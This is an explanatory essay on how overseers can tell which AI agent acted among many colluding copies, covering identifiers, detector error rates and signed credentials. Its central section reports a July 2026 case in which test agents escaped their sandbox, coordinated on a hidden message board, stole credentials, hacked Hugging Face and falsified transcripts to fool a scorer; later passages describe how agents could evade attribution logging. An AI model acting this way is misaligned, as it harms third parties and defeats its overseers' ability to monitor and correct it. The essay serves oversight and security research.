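# Identifying which agent did what in a group of colluding AI agents

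## What it means to attribute an action to one agent

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools that let it open files, run code and send messages. Firms now run dozens or thousands of these agents, often as copies of a single model. When one of them leaks or sabotages something, somebody has to find out which one did it. Attribution means identifying the running copy, the logged run or the account responsible for an observed action.

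Suppose a company sets twenty copies of one model to work on its quarterly accounts, and an unpublished revenue figure then appears on a public forum. File records show that six of the copies had opened the spreadsheet containing the figure, so the overseer has six suspects. The overseer here is whoever must find out which agent acted, such as a developer, an investigator or perhaps an automated monitor.

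### Three questions about one leak

"Which one did it?" can mean several things here. The overseer may want to know which copy sent the figure out of the company. Or the overseer may want to know which copy departed from instructions, and that may be a different copy. If copy 4 wrongly marked the figure as cleared for release and copy 7, whose job was to post cleared figures, posted it, then copy 7 leaked the figure but copy 4 broke the rules. The overseer may also want to know which copies took part in a coordinated plan. For example, copy 2 might put the figure in a summary, copy 9 file the summary in a folder, and copy 15 publish the folder along with forty others. Each step is ordinary office work, and the leak is deliberate only if the three copies arranged it.

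In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe how the search for a cause can fail. The record may have gaps, or the decisive step may be hard to identify even in a complete record. Sometimes there is no decisive step, because the harm resulted from many actions that were each reasonable on their own. They call this diffuse causation, and say that an overseer can then attribute the harm only to the participating agents as a group.

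That seems right, but several agents can cause an outcome together without colluding. Copies 2, 9 and 15 could produce the same leak by accident, through the same steps. To tell whether they planned it, the overseer needs evidence of an arrangement, such as a message or a shared note. Similar behaviour is weak evidence of a plan. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) warn in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* that shared training data and similar architectures can produce spurious signs of coordination, and twenty copies of one model have the same training data and architecture.

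### Model, account, session, instance

An overseer can attribute an action to a model, an account, a session or an instance. Naming the model may help an outsider who doesn't know where an attack came from, but it doesn't help the company in the example, because all twenty suspects run on the same model. An account is the login or key used to take the action. A session is one continuous run on one task, as recorded in a log. An instance is one running copy of an agent, and is usually what people mean when they ask which agent acted.

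*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance by its user and its context window, the text that the model has in view. On this definition, one continuous chat is one instance, and asking the model to regenerate a reply creates another. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds the available tools and the memory, and compares an instance to a running program with its own process number. It also points out that the hardware does not identify an instance, because one machine can process requests from several instances in a single batch.

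Most identifiers already in use do not distinguish individual instances of an AI system. User accounts separate the activities of different users (Chan et al., 2024), but not those of one user's many instances. Access tokens for online services usually identify a user or a device. A request can carry the name of the AI system that sent it, but any attacker can copy that name. Some proposed identifiers would distinguish between two conversations with the same model, but the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged these proposals too early in their development to assess.

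Reid and colleagues treat attributing an action to one agent as tractable where one organisation governs every agent, because each instance can be given its own persistent ID and have its actions logged against it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) maintains that there is no deterministic way to distinguish one agent among thousands of structurally identical ones. These claims can both be true, because an ID is attached to a copy from outside and works only while it stays with the right copy. If the ID is removed or another copy uses it, little in the copy itself would show which ID it had been given.

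It is easier to attribute an action to one person than to one AI agent, because a person has one body, which is in one place at a time and has the same fingerprints from birth. Copies of a model start with the same weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds) and differ only in what they have read and done since. The nearest human case is identical twins. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) mentions a Brazilian paternity dispute in which a DNA test could not show which twin was the father and neither would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support.

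AI agents add difficulties that twins do not. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder who asks an assistant to speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models. Three months later, federal investigators arrive to ask about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network. By then the small agents that probed the routers no longer exist. The investigators can trace the access to an agent that gave its name and build number, but nobody will admit to having run it. Arbel and colleagues observe that starting another instance is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity.

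They also question whether singling out one agent is useful. Suppose one twin, Betty, misbehaves and her sister Anna always takes the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not restrain Betty. If both are content whenever either gets her way, Anna will confess to Betty's misdeeds so that Betty can continue, and the law does better to treat the two as one agent. By that reasoning, twenty copies with a common goal should also be treated as one agent, and identifying which copy acted accomplishes little.

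This is persuasive as an argument about deterrence, but an overseer has other reasons to identify the instance. Someone must revoke the leaking copy's access, find out what else it had read, and learn whether it acted on a tendency that all twenty share or on something only it had come across. Courts may also want to know which instance was responsible. In a post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, Srinivasan argues that without a record of what passed between agents at each handoff, a plaintiff can hardly establish which agent in a chain caused the harm, and a court has no basis for dividing the fault among the companies that built them.

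### What the overseer has to go on

Evidence comes in five main kinds. A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of identity, so the credential used to open the spreadsheet points to its registered holder. Logs record an agent's messages and tool calls in order, so the overseer can retrace what each copy did. Style covers an agent's habits of wording and work, such as which files it opens first. Marks planted beforehand, such as a different last digit in each copy's version of the figure, show which version leaked. Internal activations are the numbers a model computes to produce each word, and whoever runs the model can search them for signs of a hidden plan.

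Style looks more promising for telling apart different models than copies of the same model, since identical weights tend to produce identical habits. Copies that have had different tasks and instructions may still behave somewhat differently.

### Missing the guilty and accusing the innocent

Any test, whatever evidence it uses, can miss a guilty agent or flag one that took no part (a false accusation). A stricter test produces fewer false accusations but misses more guilty agents.

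How much either error matters depends on how many of the suspects are guilty, and this is hard to judge by intuition. Suppose that an overseer runs 1,000 agents, of which 3 are guilty. (A group of 1,000 is realistic. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on a secret message board in the July 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face.) The test catches 90% of guilty agents and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. On average, it flags 2.7 of the 3 guilty agents and about 10 of the 997 innocent ones. The overseer therefore accuses about 13 agents, and only about one in five of them is guilty.

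The general rule is short. Write π for the share of agents that are guilty, T for the share of guilty agents that the test catches, and F for the share of innocent agents that it wrongly flags. Then

share of the accused who are guilty = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

With π = 0.003, T = 0.9 and F = 0.01, this gives 0.21. For nine accusations in ten to be correct with T unchanged, F would have to fall to about 0.0003, or one innocent agent accused in every 3,300.

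The same arithmetic applies when security agencies screen employees with lie detectors. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that includes 10 spies, and assumes a polygraph more accurate than the evidence supports. If the test is set to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. Raising the threshold for failing someone reduces that number to 39, but then 8 of the 10 spies pass.

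Detectors for AI agents currently do no better. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied programs that use the record of an agent's tool calls to detect whether planted instructions have taken it over. One of their detectors ranks a random hijacked session above a random harmless one about 88% of the time, but if 2% of sessions are hijacked, it raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one. This problem tends to be hard to see in published evaluations because they include so many attacks. In the eleven that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test samples, far more than any company should expect among its own sessions. The detector's results also come from tests in which attackers didn't try to evade it, whereas colluding agents might well try.

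One way to reduce the share of false accusations is to narrow the pool of suspects before testing. If the same 90%-and-1% test is given only to the six copies that opened the spreadsheet, and one of them is guilty, it will flag an innocent copy in about one in twenty such investigations, and roughly 95% of the copies it flags will be guilty. Investigators can also treat a positive result only as a reason to look further, which is the only use the National Research Council would allow for the polygraph. A second test with the same error rates, applied to the dozen or so copies flagged out of the thousand, would leave on average 2.4 guilty copies and 0.1 innocent ones. But this works only if the two tests' errors are independent. That assumption is doubtful for copies of one model, because a quirk that makes an innocent copy look guilty on one test may well do so on the next.

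### What changes when agents collude

These calculations assume that the suspects are passive and that the list of six is complete. The list would be incomplete if one of the six had passed the figure to a seventh copy that never accessed the spreadsheet.

Colluders are agents that pool information or coordinate against the overseer's rules, usually written as c colluders among n agents. If the overseer has put a different last digit in each copy's version of the figure, a lone leaker cannot tell that the digit is a mark. Two colluders who compare their versions can see that it is, and can change or drop it. Fingerprinting codes address this problem mathematically. They are sets of hidden marks designed so that a mixture of several copies can still be traced to one of the colluders.

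Colluders can also mix their outputs. If three copies each write a third of a document, a test that looks for a single author may match each of them only weakly. Colluders can act for one another, so that one copy reads a secret and another sends it. In credential laundering, an agent acts through a credential that it has borrowed, stolen, forged or newly created, so that the record points elsewhere. The log may then lead to the wrong agent even if every line is accurate.

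Framing is worse because it raises the rate at which innocent agents are flagged. The 1% rate of false flags in the worked example assumes that nobody is trying to incriminate the agents being tested. If a colluder imitates another copy's style or plants that copy's mark in the leaked text, the rate for that copy can be anything up to 100%. *IDs for AI Systems* lists a similar threat called "instance spoofing", in which an attacker attaches a genuine ID to its own instances. Idowu and colleagues expect problems with schemes that reward agents for informing on each other, since a capable agent could learn to file false reports against its competitors. Confessions are no more trustworthy if the copies resemble Anna and Betty, because an instance that is about to finish its task and stop running loses little by taking the blame.

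The same paper, published in January 2026, examines which methods used against cartels and bid-rigging, from fines to rewards for informers, could carry over to AI agents. It names two difficulties in this field. One is the attribution problem, the difficulty of tracing emergent coordination to specific agents. An audit may establish that collusion took place without establishing which agent, component or training choice was responsible. According to the paper, investigators can trace a human cartel's decisions to individuals, but it is extraordinarily hard to determine which network weights produced a collusive outcome. This comparison is a little unfair, because convicting a price-fixer doesn't require finding the neurons responsible. The counterpart of naming a person is naming an AI instance, and a good log may be enough for that.

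The other difficulty is identity fluidity, which has no such easy answer. Developers can fork an agent (copy it and let the copies diverge), modify it or reset it with almost no effort. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a developer who, after a sanction against "Model A", deploys "Model A.1" with one percent of its parameters shifted to start again with a clean reputation. Nobody has settled how much an agent must change to count as a new one. In the company with the leaked figure, the overseer may establish by Friday that copy 7 was responsible, then find that it stopped running on Wednesday night after handing its notes to a copy that started on Thursday morning.

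## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, and about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another.

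Conditions for investigating this case were close to ideal, because OpenAI ran the agents, owned the machines they ran on and stored records of most of their actions and reasoning. Even so, the company took nine days from the start of the break-in to discover that its own agents were behind it, and published accounts of who did what still differ slightly.

Those accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report on the incident covers the agents' activity from May to late July. Wijk and colleagues, two of them from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had written. Their review mostly covers 7 to 13 July, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) attributes that limit to OpenAI.

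### One credential for everybody

The agents needed software packages for their work but were not supposed to have internet access, so OpenAI gave them an internal package server called Artifactory. By design, many of the agents logged in to it with the same credential. An entry made with that credential could have come from any agent that shared it.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not find a file that its task required. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. The shared credential let them write to the server, so they did not have to break into anything. By 26 May, agents had used tips from this message board to reach the internet.

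A month later, on 26 June, one agent used the shared credential and a forged token to obtain a genuine token with administrator rights. Another agent used the new token to create a permanent user account. Anyone tracing that account back would reach the administrator token, then the forged one, and finally a login that every agent had. This was in effect credential laundering, although the agents seem to have wanted to gain access rather than to hide their identities.

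OpenAI rebuilt the server on 6 July and removed the shared credential from new workloads. Two days later the agents had another message board. They created folders on the server and wrote their messages in the folder names. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this required no login, so the agents wrote without any credential, whereas they had all used the shared one on the first board.

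Agents then began sharing stolen credentials. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset, checked that they worked, and posted them to the board. On 11 July, agents extracted credentials for Hugging Face's own production systems, which were on the board within half an hour. An agent in a separate evaluation run used one to get keys to cloud storage and reported that the keys were valid. Another agent used a production credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. That agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public, while most of the others ran on an unreleased research model. Hugging Face could see that somebody held a valid credential, but the credential did not identify which of several hundred agents was using it.

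On 13 July, the agents stole the package server's signing key, which lets anyone who has it create valid administrator tokens. Six days later, agents running a third model in a separate evaluation found the key material in an openly readable part of the server, next to code for forging tokens. They made a new administrator token, and it worked. They did not need any contact with the agents that had stolen the key. An investigator tracing the administrator login of 19 July would have to attribute the theft of the key to one group and its use to another.

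### Two investigations meet

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who had carried it out. Its staff had used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, and within hours they had a timeline and a list of the credentials involved. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system working from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, but says the company did not know which language model the system used.

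OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, one of its monitoring tools alerted staff to odd activity by accounts connected with the package server. Staff traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through one specified flaw and bring back a secret string called the flag. They began shutting the test down, but still had no reason to connect it with Hugging Face.

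The link between OpenAI's agents and the intrusion emerged on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored under an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The responders wrote to Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because of the attack, a reply that Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picks out as the best detail of the story. By OpenAI's own account, two of the credentials had already been cancelled for this reason. Hugging Face also reported that its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account.

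These three matches are not equally strong. Two unrelated thieves can hold the same credential, and OpenAI treats that match only as making a common source possible. The server name is stronger evidence because the server was OpenAI's own. All three matches depended on the agents being careless. They kept using one outside account from 9 to 13 July and sent requests through their developer's machine. Colluders trying to hide their origin would have avoided both. From the three matches, OpenAI had identified itself as the company responsible but had not yet identified any particular agent.

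### The warnings that came first

OpenAI had noticed the agents three times before the break-in. Each time, it could have discovered that agents were working together, but it could not have connected them to Hugging Face, which they had not yet compromised.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected an agent systematically probing the internal network. Responders traced the probing to an ExploitGym evaluation and recognised that the agents were using the package server as an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

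On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the server, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control. They treated this as a server compromise, so they took the server offline, revoked credentials, fixed the vulnerability and reported it to the manufacturer. The tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of the response did not realise that the board existed or how significant the messages were. The switch to a fresh server also cleared the board.

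The June episode is the most instructive of these because the attribution was correct. People at OpenAI knew which evaluation was responsible and how its agents were communicating, but they had no rule that unauthorised communication between agents was a reason to stop. OpenAI has since begun writing one.

OpenAI also had software that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and flags trouble. This software did not run on these evaluations. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be right, but OpenAI improved the software with this incident in mind, so the estimate is little evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar one.

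### Models, runs and single agents

OpenAI could later say with some confidence which models had been involved. The unreleased research model drove the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the research model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%. They count about 700 agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

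Below the level of the model, the technical report varies in how precisely it attributes actions. It attributes some to a single agent, such as the note of 12 May and the posting of the 14 credentials. It attributes others to an "evaluation workload". One such run encrypted a private dataset, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public page. Much of the rest is attributed only to "agents". They harvested Hugging Face's credentials for its private network, cloud services and messaging platform, and took over a cluster of OpenAI's own machines on 19 July. Agents running on one or other of the two models also ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

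Wijk and colleagues go further, because they follow agents by the names that the agents gave themselves on the board.

| Event | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main message board begins, 8 July | research-model agents | PHASEONE10841 |
| Hugging Face user credentials posted, 10 July | a research-model agent | 38148c |
| Files read from a Hugging Face server, 11 July | a research-model agent | 38148c |
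| First commands run on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | an agent | JAN183411 |
| Signing key stolen, 13 July | agents, some running the research model | no single agent; CDA23 an important coordinator |
| New administrator token forged, 19 July | agents of a different internal model | outside the period reviewed |

Without the agents' names, a reader of OpenAI's technical report cannot tell that the agent that posted the credentials on 10 July also found the first way into Hugging Face's files the next morning. The report also seems to undercount the agents behind the principal chain of compromise. It attributes the chain, from reading files to setting up private command channels, to "an instance" of the research model, whereas Wijk and colleagues divide those steps between 38148c and JAN183411, though "an instance" may just be loose wording. OpenAI also reports that 38148c found 14 working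 credentials, while Wijk and colleagues report two. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so neither report explains the differences.

If the names are right, several agents carried out the Hugging Face intrusion together. PHASEONE10841 started the search for Hugging Face credentials on 9 July, after noticing a restricted dataset that looked useful. 38148c found some, probably on an assignment from an agent called MARB051, and then worked out how to read files. An agent called CURRENT repeated the method and posted it for everyone. MARB051 dropped its other work and set up a place on the board to organise the attack. JAN183411 managed to run commands and began directing others. Most of these steps were breaches in themselves, unlike those behind the leaked revenue figure, which could each pass for ordinary office work. An overseer with the transcripts can assign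 each step to an agent, but a report that named only one agent as the hacker would be misleading.

Removing its leaders would not have stopped the attack for good either. A large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. All eleven agents that they rank as the attack's main coordinators stopped by then or soon after. The remaining agents carried on and downloaded Hugging Face's source code in the first hour of 13 July.

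### Where the names came from

The right-hand column of that table came from transcripts, which record each agent's actions and chain of thought. Server records could not have produced it. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. Because a transcript shows an agent composing a message, investigators can match a message on the board to the agent that wrote it without relying on logins.

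Wijk and colleagues tested how well this works by having an AI analyst search for the writer of each of 100 randomly chosen messages. The analyst found the exact action that produced each of 93 messages. For six more, it found an agent that had probably written the message or a script that posted it, but not the exact action. It could not attribute the last message to any agent. Two of the six belonged to an agent whose machine had been reset, which erased part of its transcript and the corresponding part of its memory. In its chain of thought, this agent puzzled over messages under its own name that it did not remember sending.

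The success rate of 93 to 99 percent depended on having nearly all the transcripts. OpenAI had first supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion itself, but this search missed most of the participants. With those transcripts, Wijk and colleagues identified the writers of only 3 out of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI identified 6 with a more thorough search, and about a quarter in a larger test of its own. The fuller set came from a much simpler search for any transcript that mentioned the board's location on the server, which found nearly all of the participants.

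The agents' chosen names also confused Wijk and colleagues, who at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in some project and for a time doubted that a name referred to the same agent throughout. Once they could trace messages to transcripts, they concluded that it usually did.

The agents had the same problem identifying one another. On 13 July, one of them admitted on the board that it had posted under another's name by mistake and set off an action that nobody wanted. Another worried in its reasoning that anyone could post under any name. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. Each published a public key under its name and attached to each later message a signature that only the holder of the matching private key could have made. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, well under 1% of the traffic since 8 July.

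A scheme like this can show that two messages were signed with the same key, but not that the first came from the agent it named. It can't distinguish between agents that share a key. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. But an overseer reading the board later could also use the signatures, which give more evidence of who wrote a message than the shared credential did.

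### How far the transcripts can be trusted

At least a fifth of the agents examined showed a clear interest in falsifying their transcripts. They had worked out how to compute the test's secret flag without hacking anything, but wanted to alter the transcripts because they believed an automated scorer would read them and fail the agents for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have just submitted the flag. Working together, they developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. In one trial, the transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST".

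OpenAI states that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found falsified commands or outputs in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, or about 7%. The count is a minimum because their automated search missed at least one known case, that of PHASEONE10841. OpenAI's statement and this finding can both be true only if its graders and monitors read a different record from the one Wijk and colleagues received.

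The damage was still small. Every falsification that Wijk and colleagues found was an obvious trial, and the same transcript showed the preparations for it. They found no agent that had changed an earlier entry, though some tried. They are less sure about the board, because agents had administrator control of the machines it ran on by 19 July and OpenAI did not copy it until the 20th.

The chain of thought was the most reliable evidence. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents planning to falsify their own reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. They are not sure why, but suggest it may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chain of thought, so the agents had never learned that what they wrote there might count against them.

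This does not show that transcripts can expose colluders in general, because these agents made little effort to hide who had done what. They were trying to keep an automated scorer from detecting how they had obtained the flag, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to evade human investigators. Agents that expected a person to trace their messages could use several names, post through each other's scripts or keep their intentions out of their reasoning. Nobody knows what the 93 in 100 figure would be for such agents.

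Another weakness was that the investigators relied on a model whose copies were among the suspects. No team could read the transcripts in six days, so Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. They noticed no lies from the model, but it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they concede that they might have missed deliberate deception. Hugging Face had avoided this problem by accident. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data, so it used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines.

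The order of events is partly an estimate. The transcripts had only rough start and end times, so the investigators estimated the other times from moments when an agent saw the time. In tests, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. Such errors matter little for the broad sequence of events, but they matter more when deciding which of two agents had an idea first.

### What OpenAI changed

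Early on 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories on the package server that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They did not need to know which agent had made which account. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down every known workload running the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all use of the model. Shutting down all the suspected agents is sensible when they share weights and the danger is pressing.

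As part of its longer-term plan, OpenAI is isolating its test environments more strictly and cutting their routes to the internet. It is adding common monitoring of logins, permissions and network traffic, more sensors on individual machines, and decoys meant to expose an intruder. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is also building a switch that can halt evaluations by workload type, agent type or task.

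Better records of logins and traffic should help the next investigation. But the plan does not include a separate credential for each agent, and the new switch sorts agents into groups. This is a little surprising, because the original controls were supposed to address "insufficient attribution" of a model's network actions, among other risks. OpenAI closed this particular vulnerability by removing the shared credential from new workloads in July and later removing the package server from the environment. The plan leaves open how an overseer would tell agents apart on the next service they share.

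### Was it collusion?

The agents had not agreed to collude when they started, and did not know of one another. Most of those that found the board were stuck. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate through an official tool in other settings, and believes that the habit carried over. Wijk and colleagues add that agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions. One agent had paused because its task did not authorise an attack on Hugging Face, but it went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

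The agents' conduct after finding the board is harder to excuse. They divided up the work, appointed owners for shared projects and gave each other the right to veto risky steps. They often wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of budget and talked them into experiments that would probably ruin their own task but might teach the others something.

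None of the agents told a human, either. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that considered doing so and found between three and six. A scheme that rewards informers would have attracted few of these agents, although they had no obvious channel for reporting and nobody had offered them a reward.

Most of the 1,200 therefore count as colluders even though they met by chance, just as someone who joins a burglary halfway through is still an accomplice. But colluders can be involved to very different degrees. About 500 of the 1,200 never took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so an overseer who treated use of the board as proof of hacking would be wrong about four times in ten. Agents that had joined the board earlier were much more likely to take part. Of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

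Other agents saw what was happening and kept out of it. One wrote in its reasoning that the board showed others taking control of Hugging Face's servers, which it called "clearly unethical," and added, "We won't." Its transcript contains the board's address, as the others' do, so the search that found the colluders would have found this agent too.

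## What credentials prove, and what sharing them destroys

Many of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion used one shared login, so the server's records could not be used to tell them apart. The usual remedy is to give each instance its own key and have it sign every request.

The signatures work like the ones some agents in the intrusion used on their message board, except that the overseer records which instance each public key belongs to. If copy 7 signs its request to open the revenue spreadsheet, the file server can verify the signature, store it, and give it to an investigator months later. The signature proves that somebody with copy 7's private key made exactly that request.

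Agents also act for people and start other agents, so the overseer needs to know where each agent's authority came from. Suppose the finance director asks copy 4 to prepare the accounts, and copy 4 starts a helper to check currency conversions. The director signs a statement saying that copy 4's key may read the finance folder until Friday. Copy 4 signs a second statement saying that the helper's key may read one file in that folder until noon. The helper presents both statements with its own signed request. The file server works back from the helper's key to copy 4's and then to the director's, checking that nobody passed on more permission than they had. These records are stored, so the overseer can later trace the helper's action to the director.

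### Identifiers and delegation

Researchers proposed parts of this scheme before agents were common in business. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests unique identifiers that link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. In their proposal for instance IDs, Chan and colleagues give each identifier one part for the system and one for the instance. They also attach information such as past incidents and the IDs of any instances that the instance started or that started it.

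Chan and colleagues use a telephone scam to show how these links could be used. A user tells an agent to defraud people, and the agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps at different AI companies, to make the calls. The telephone company stores each caller's ID with its record of the call. After victims complain, the police follow the links from the callers to the original agent and its user. But the links are easy to avoid. Chan and colleagues point out that a user can copy an old instance's inputs into a new one by hand, which leaves the new instance with no recorded ancestor. Colluding agents could do the same through a shared folder.

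*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) focuses on linking an agent to a person. It proposes a delegation credential that would let an outside service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular human, and that the human has permitted the action. The credential extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols people already use when they let an app read their calendar. It must identify the human, but identifying the particular agent instance is optional. That suits a hotel taking a booking, which mostly needs to know who will pay. It doesn't help an overseer tell apart twenty suspect agents that all work for the same finance director, unless the credential also identifies the instance.

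Newer industry protocols have a similar emphasis. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's payment protocol turns a user's authorisation into a signed mandate tied to the contents of one transaction, and Visa's protocol authenticates agents to merchants. *Provable Authority* proposes checking agents against the same register of authority as human staff, then issuing a single-use credential.

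General security standards are less developed. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a response to a 2026 request for information from NIST, the US standards agency, scored 16 existing security frameworks against 193 threats. It reports that no framework covers most of the threats in any of its nine categories, one of which is identity and provenance, but also that the best framework has 65.3% coverage overall. These results seem inconsistent, so the scores are at most a rough guide.

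### An agent's session in Amazon's audit log

Companies that use AWS, Amazon's cloud service, have an audit log called CloudTrail for tracking who did what. When an engineer runs a coding agent on a laptop, both normally use the engineer's access, so the log looks the same whichever of them deletes a file store. In *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (1 December 2026), the programmer Aidan Steele gives a small working example of how to record the difference.

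The process starts with environment variables, the named values that a coding agent already passes to programs it launches. Claude Code, for instance, includes one called `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`, and other agents have equivalents. When an agent runs an AWS command, a helper program from Steele's demonstration looks for these variables before it fetches credentials.

The helper then contacts an identity server run by the company. It proves that it is the genuine helper with a private key that no other program can use. The key is held in the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the Mac's hardware. Without this check, an agent could write its own helper that reported no agent was present. The identity server issues a signed token that records the user, the agent, the session and the laptop's serial number. AWS accepts the token and copies these details into CloudTrail, using a feature it had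 launched shortly before.

Steele's sample entry lists the user as "aidan", the agent as "amp", and a session identifier that leads to one conversation with that agent. The `agent_evidence` field is set to "env", meaning that the agent was identified from environment variables. With entries like this, an investigator could trace a missing file store to the conversation in which an agent deleted it. A company could also write rules that let an engineer, but not the engineer's agent, read certain files.

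The weak point is the first step, detecting the agent. Steele calls this detection best-effort and writes that agents are "generally not malicious and don't try to hide their existence". A malicious agent could launch the AWS command with a clean set of variables and detach it from its parent process, and the log would then attribute the action to the engineer. It could presumably also insert another session's identifier, so that the log would attribute the action to that session. The hardware key proves that the genuine helper made the report, but not that the information the helper saw was true.

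Steele offers the code, which an AI wrote and he has not reviewed closely, as a demonstration rather than a finished product. He intends it to help systems run more smoothly, not to secure them. It seems very useful for that purpose, because most investigations of agents concern mistakes. To identify colluding agents, Amazon would have to give each agent an identity that does not depend on the agent's cooperation. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that Amazon previewed per-agent identities the same week.

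### How common shared credentials are

Many companies do not yet give agents separate keys. In *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, a survey report for the Cloud Security Alliance, Baron (2026) asked how an agent's identity is typically represented when it acts. Respondents could give several answers. Of their organisations, 43% used shared or generic service accounts, 31% let agents work under a human's identity, and only 36% gave an agent a dedicated identity.

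These figures come from a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals, reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The title also overstates the result. Its "more than two-thirds" is the 68% of respondents who did not say they could distinguish agents' actions from humans' "very clearly", and some of them may be able to do so fairly well. In the same survey, 69% agreed at least somewhat that they could trace an agent's action to its context or initiator.

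A larger survey by the software company Postman found much the same. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*, reports that of nearly 9,000 respondents, three in ten let agents log in with the same credentials as any other program, and about a third give every agent its own identity. Companies that design their software interfaces first are better organised in most respects, but 43.2% of them let agents use ordinary shared credentials, compared with 23.0% of other companies. This may be because they also run many more agents.

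### The best guess among k suspects

Suppose that k instances hold the same key, and one of them used it to leak the revenue figure. Before looking at the record, the overseer considers all k equally likely to have done it. The record would also look exactly the same whichever of them had acted. By Bayes' rule, the record then leaves the odds where they were, and each instance is guilty with probability 1/k. Whichever instance the overseer names,

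probability of accusing the wrong instance = 1 − 1/k

The overseer names the wrong copy half the time when two copies share a key, and 95% of the time when twenty do. Neither better analysis nor a longer record of the same kind can improve on this. If the guilty copy sends a thousand more requests with the shared key, any of the twenty could equally have sent them.

In the company with the leaked figure, the overseer had six suspects because file records showed which copies had opened the spreadsheet. The records could show this only if the copies had separate logins or left some other distinguishing trace. If all twenty had used one key and left no such trace, the overseer would have had twenty suspects, and the chance of a wrong guess would have risen from 83% to 95%.

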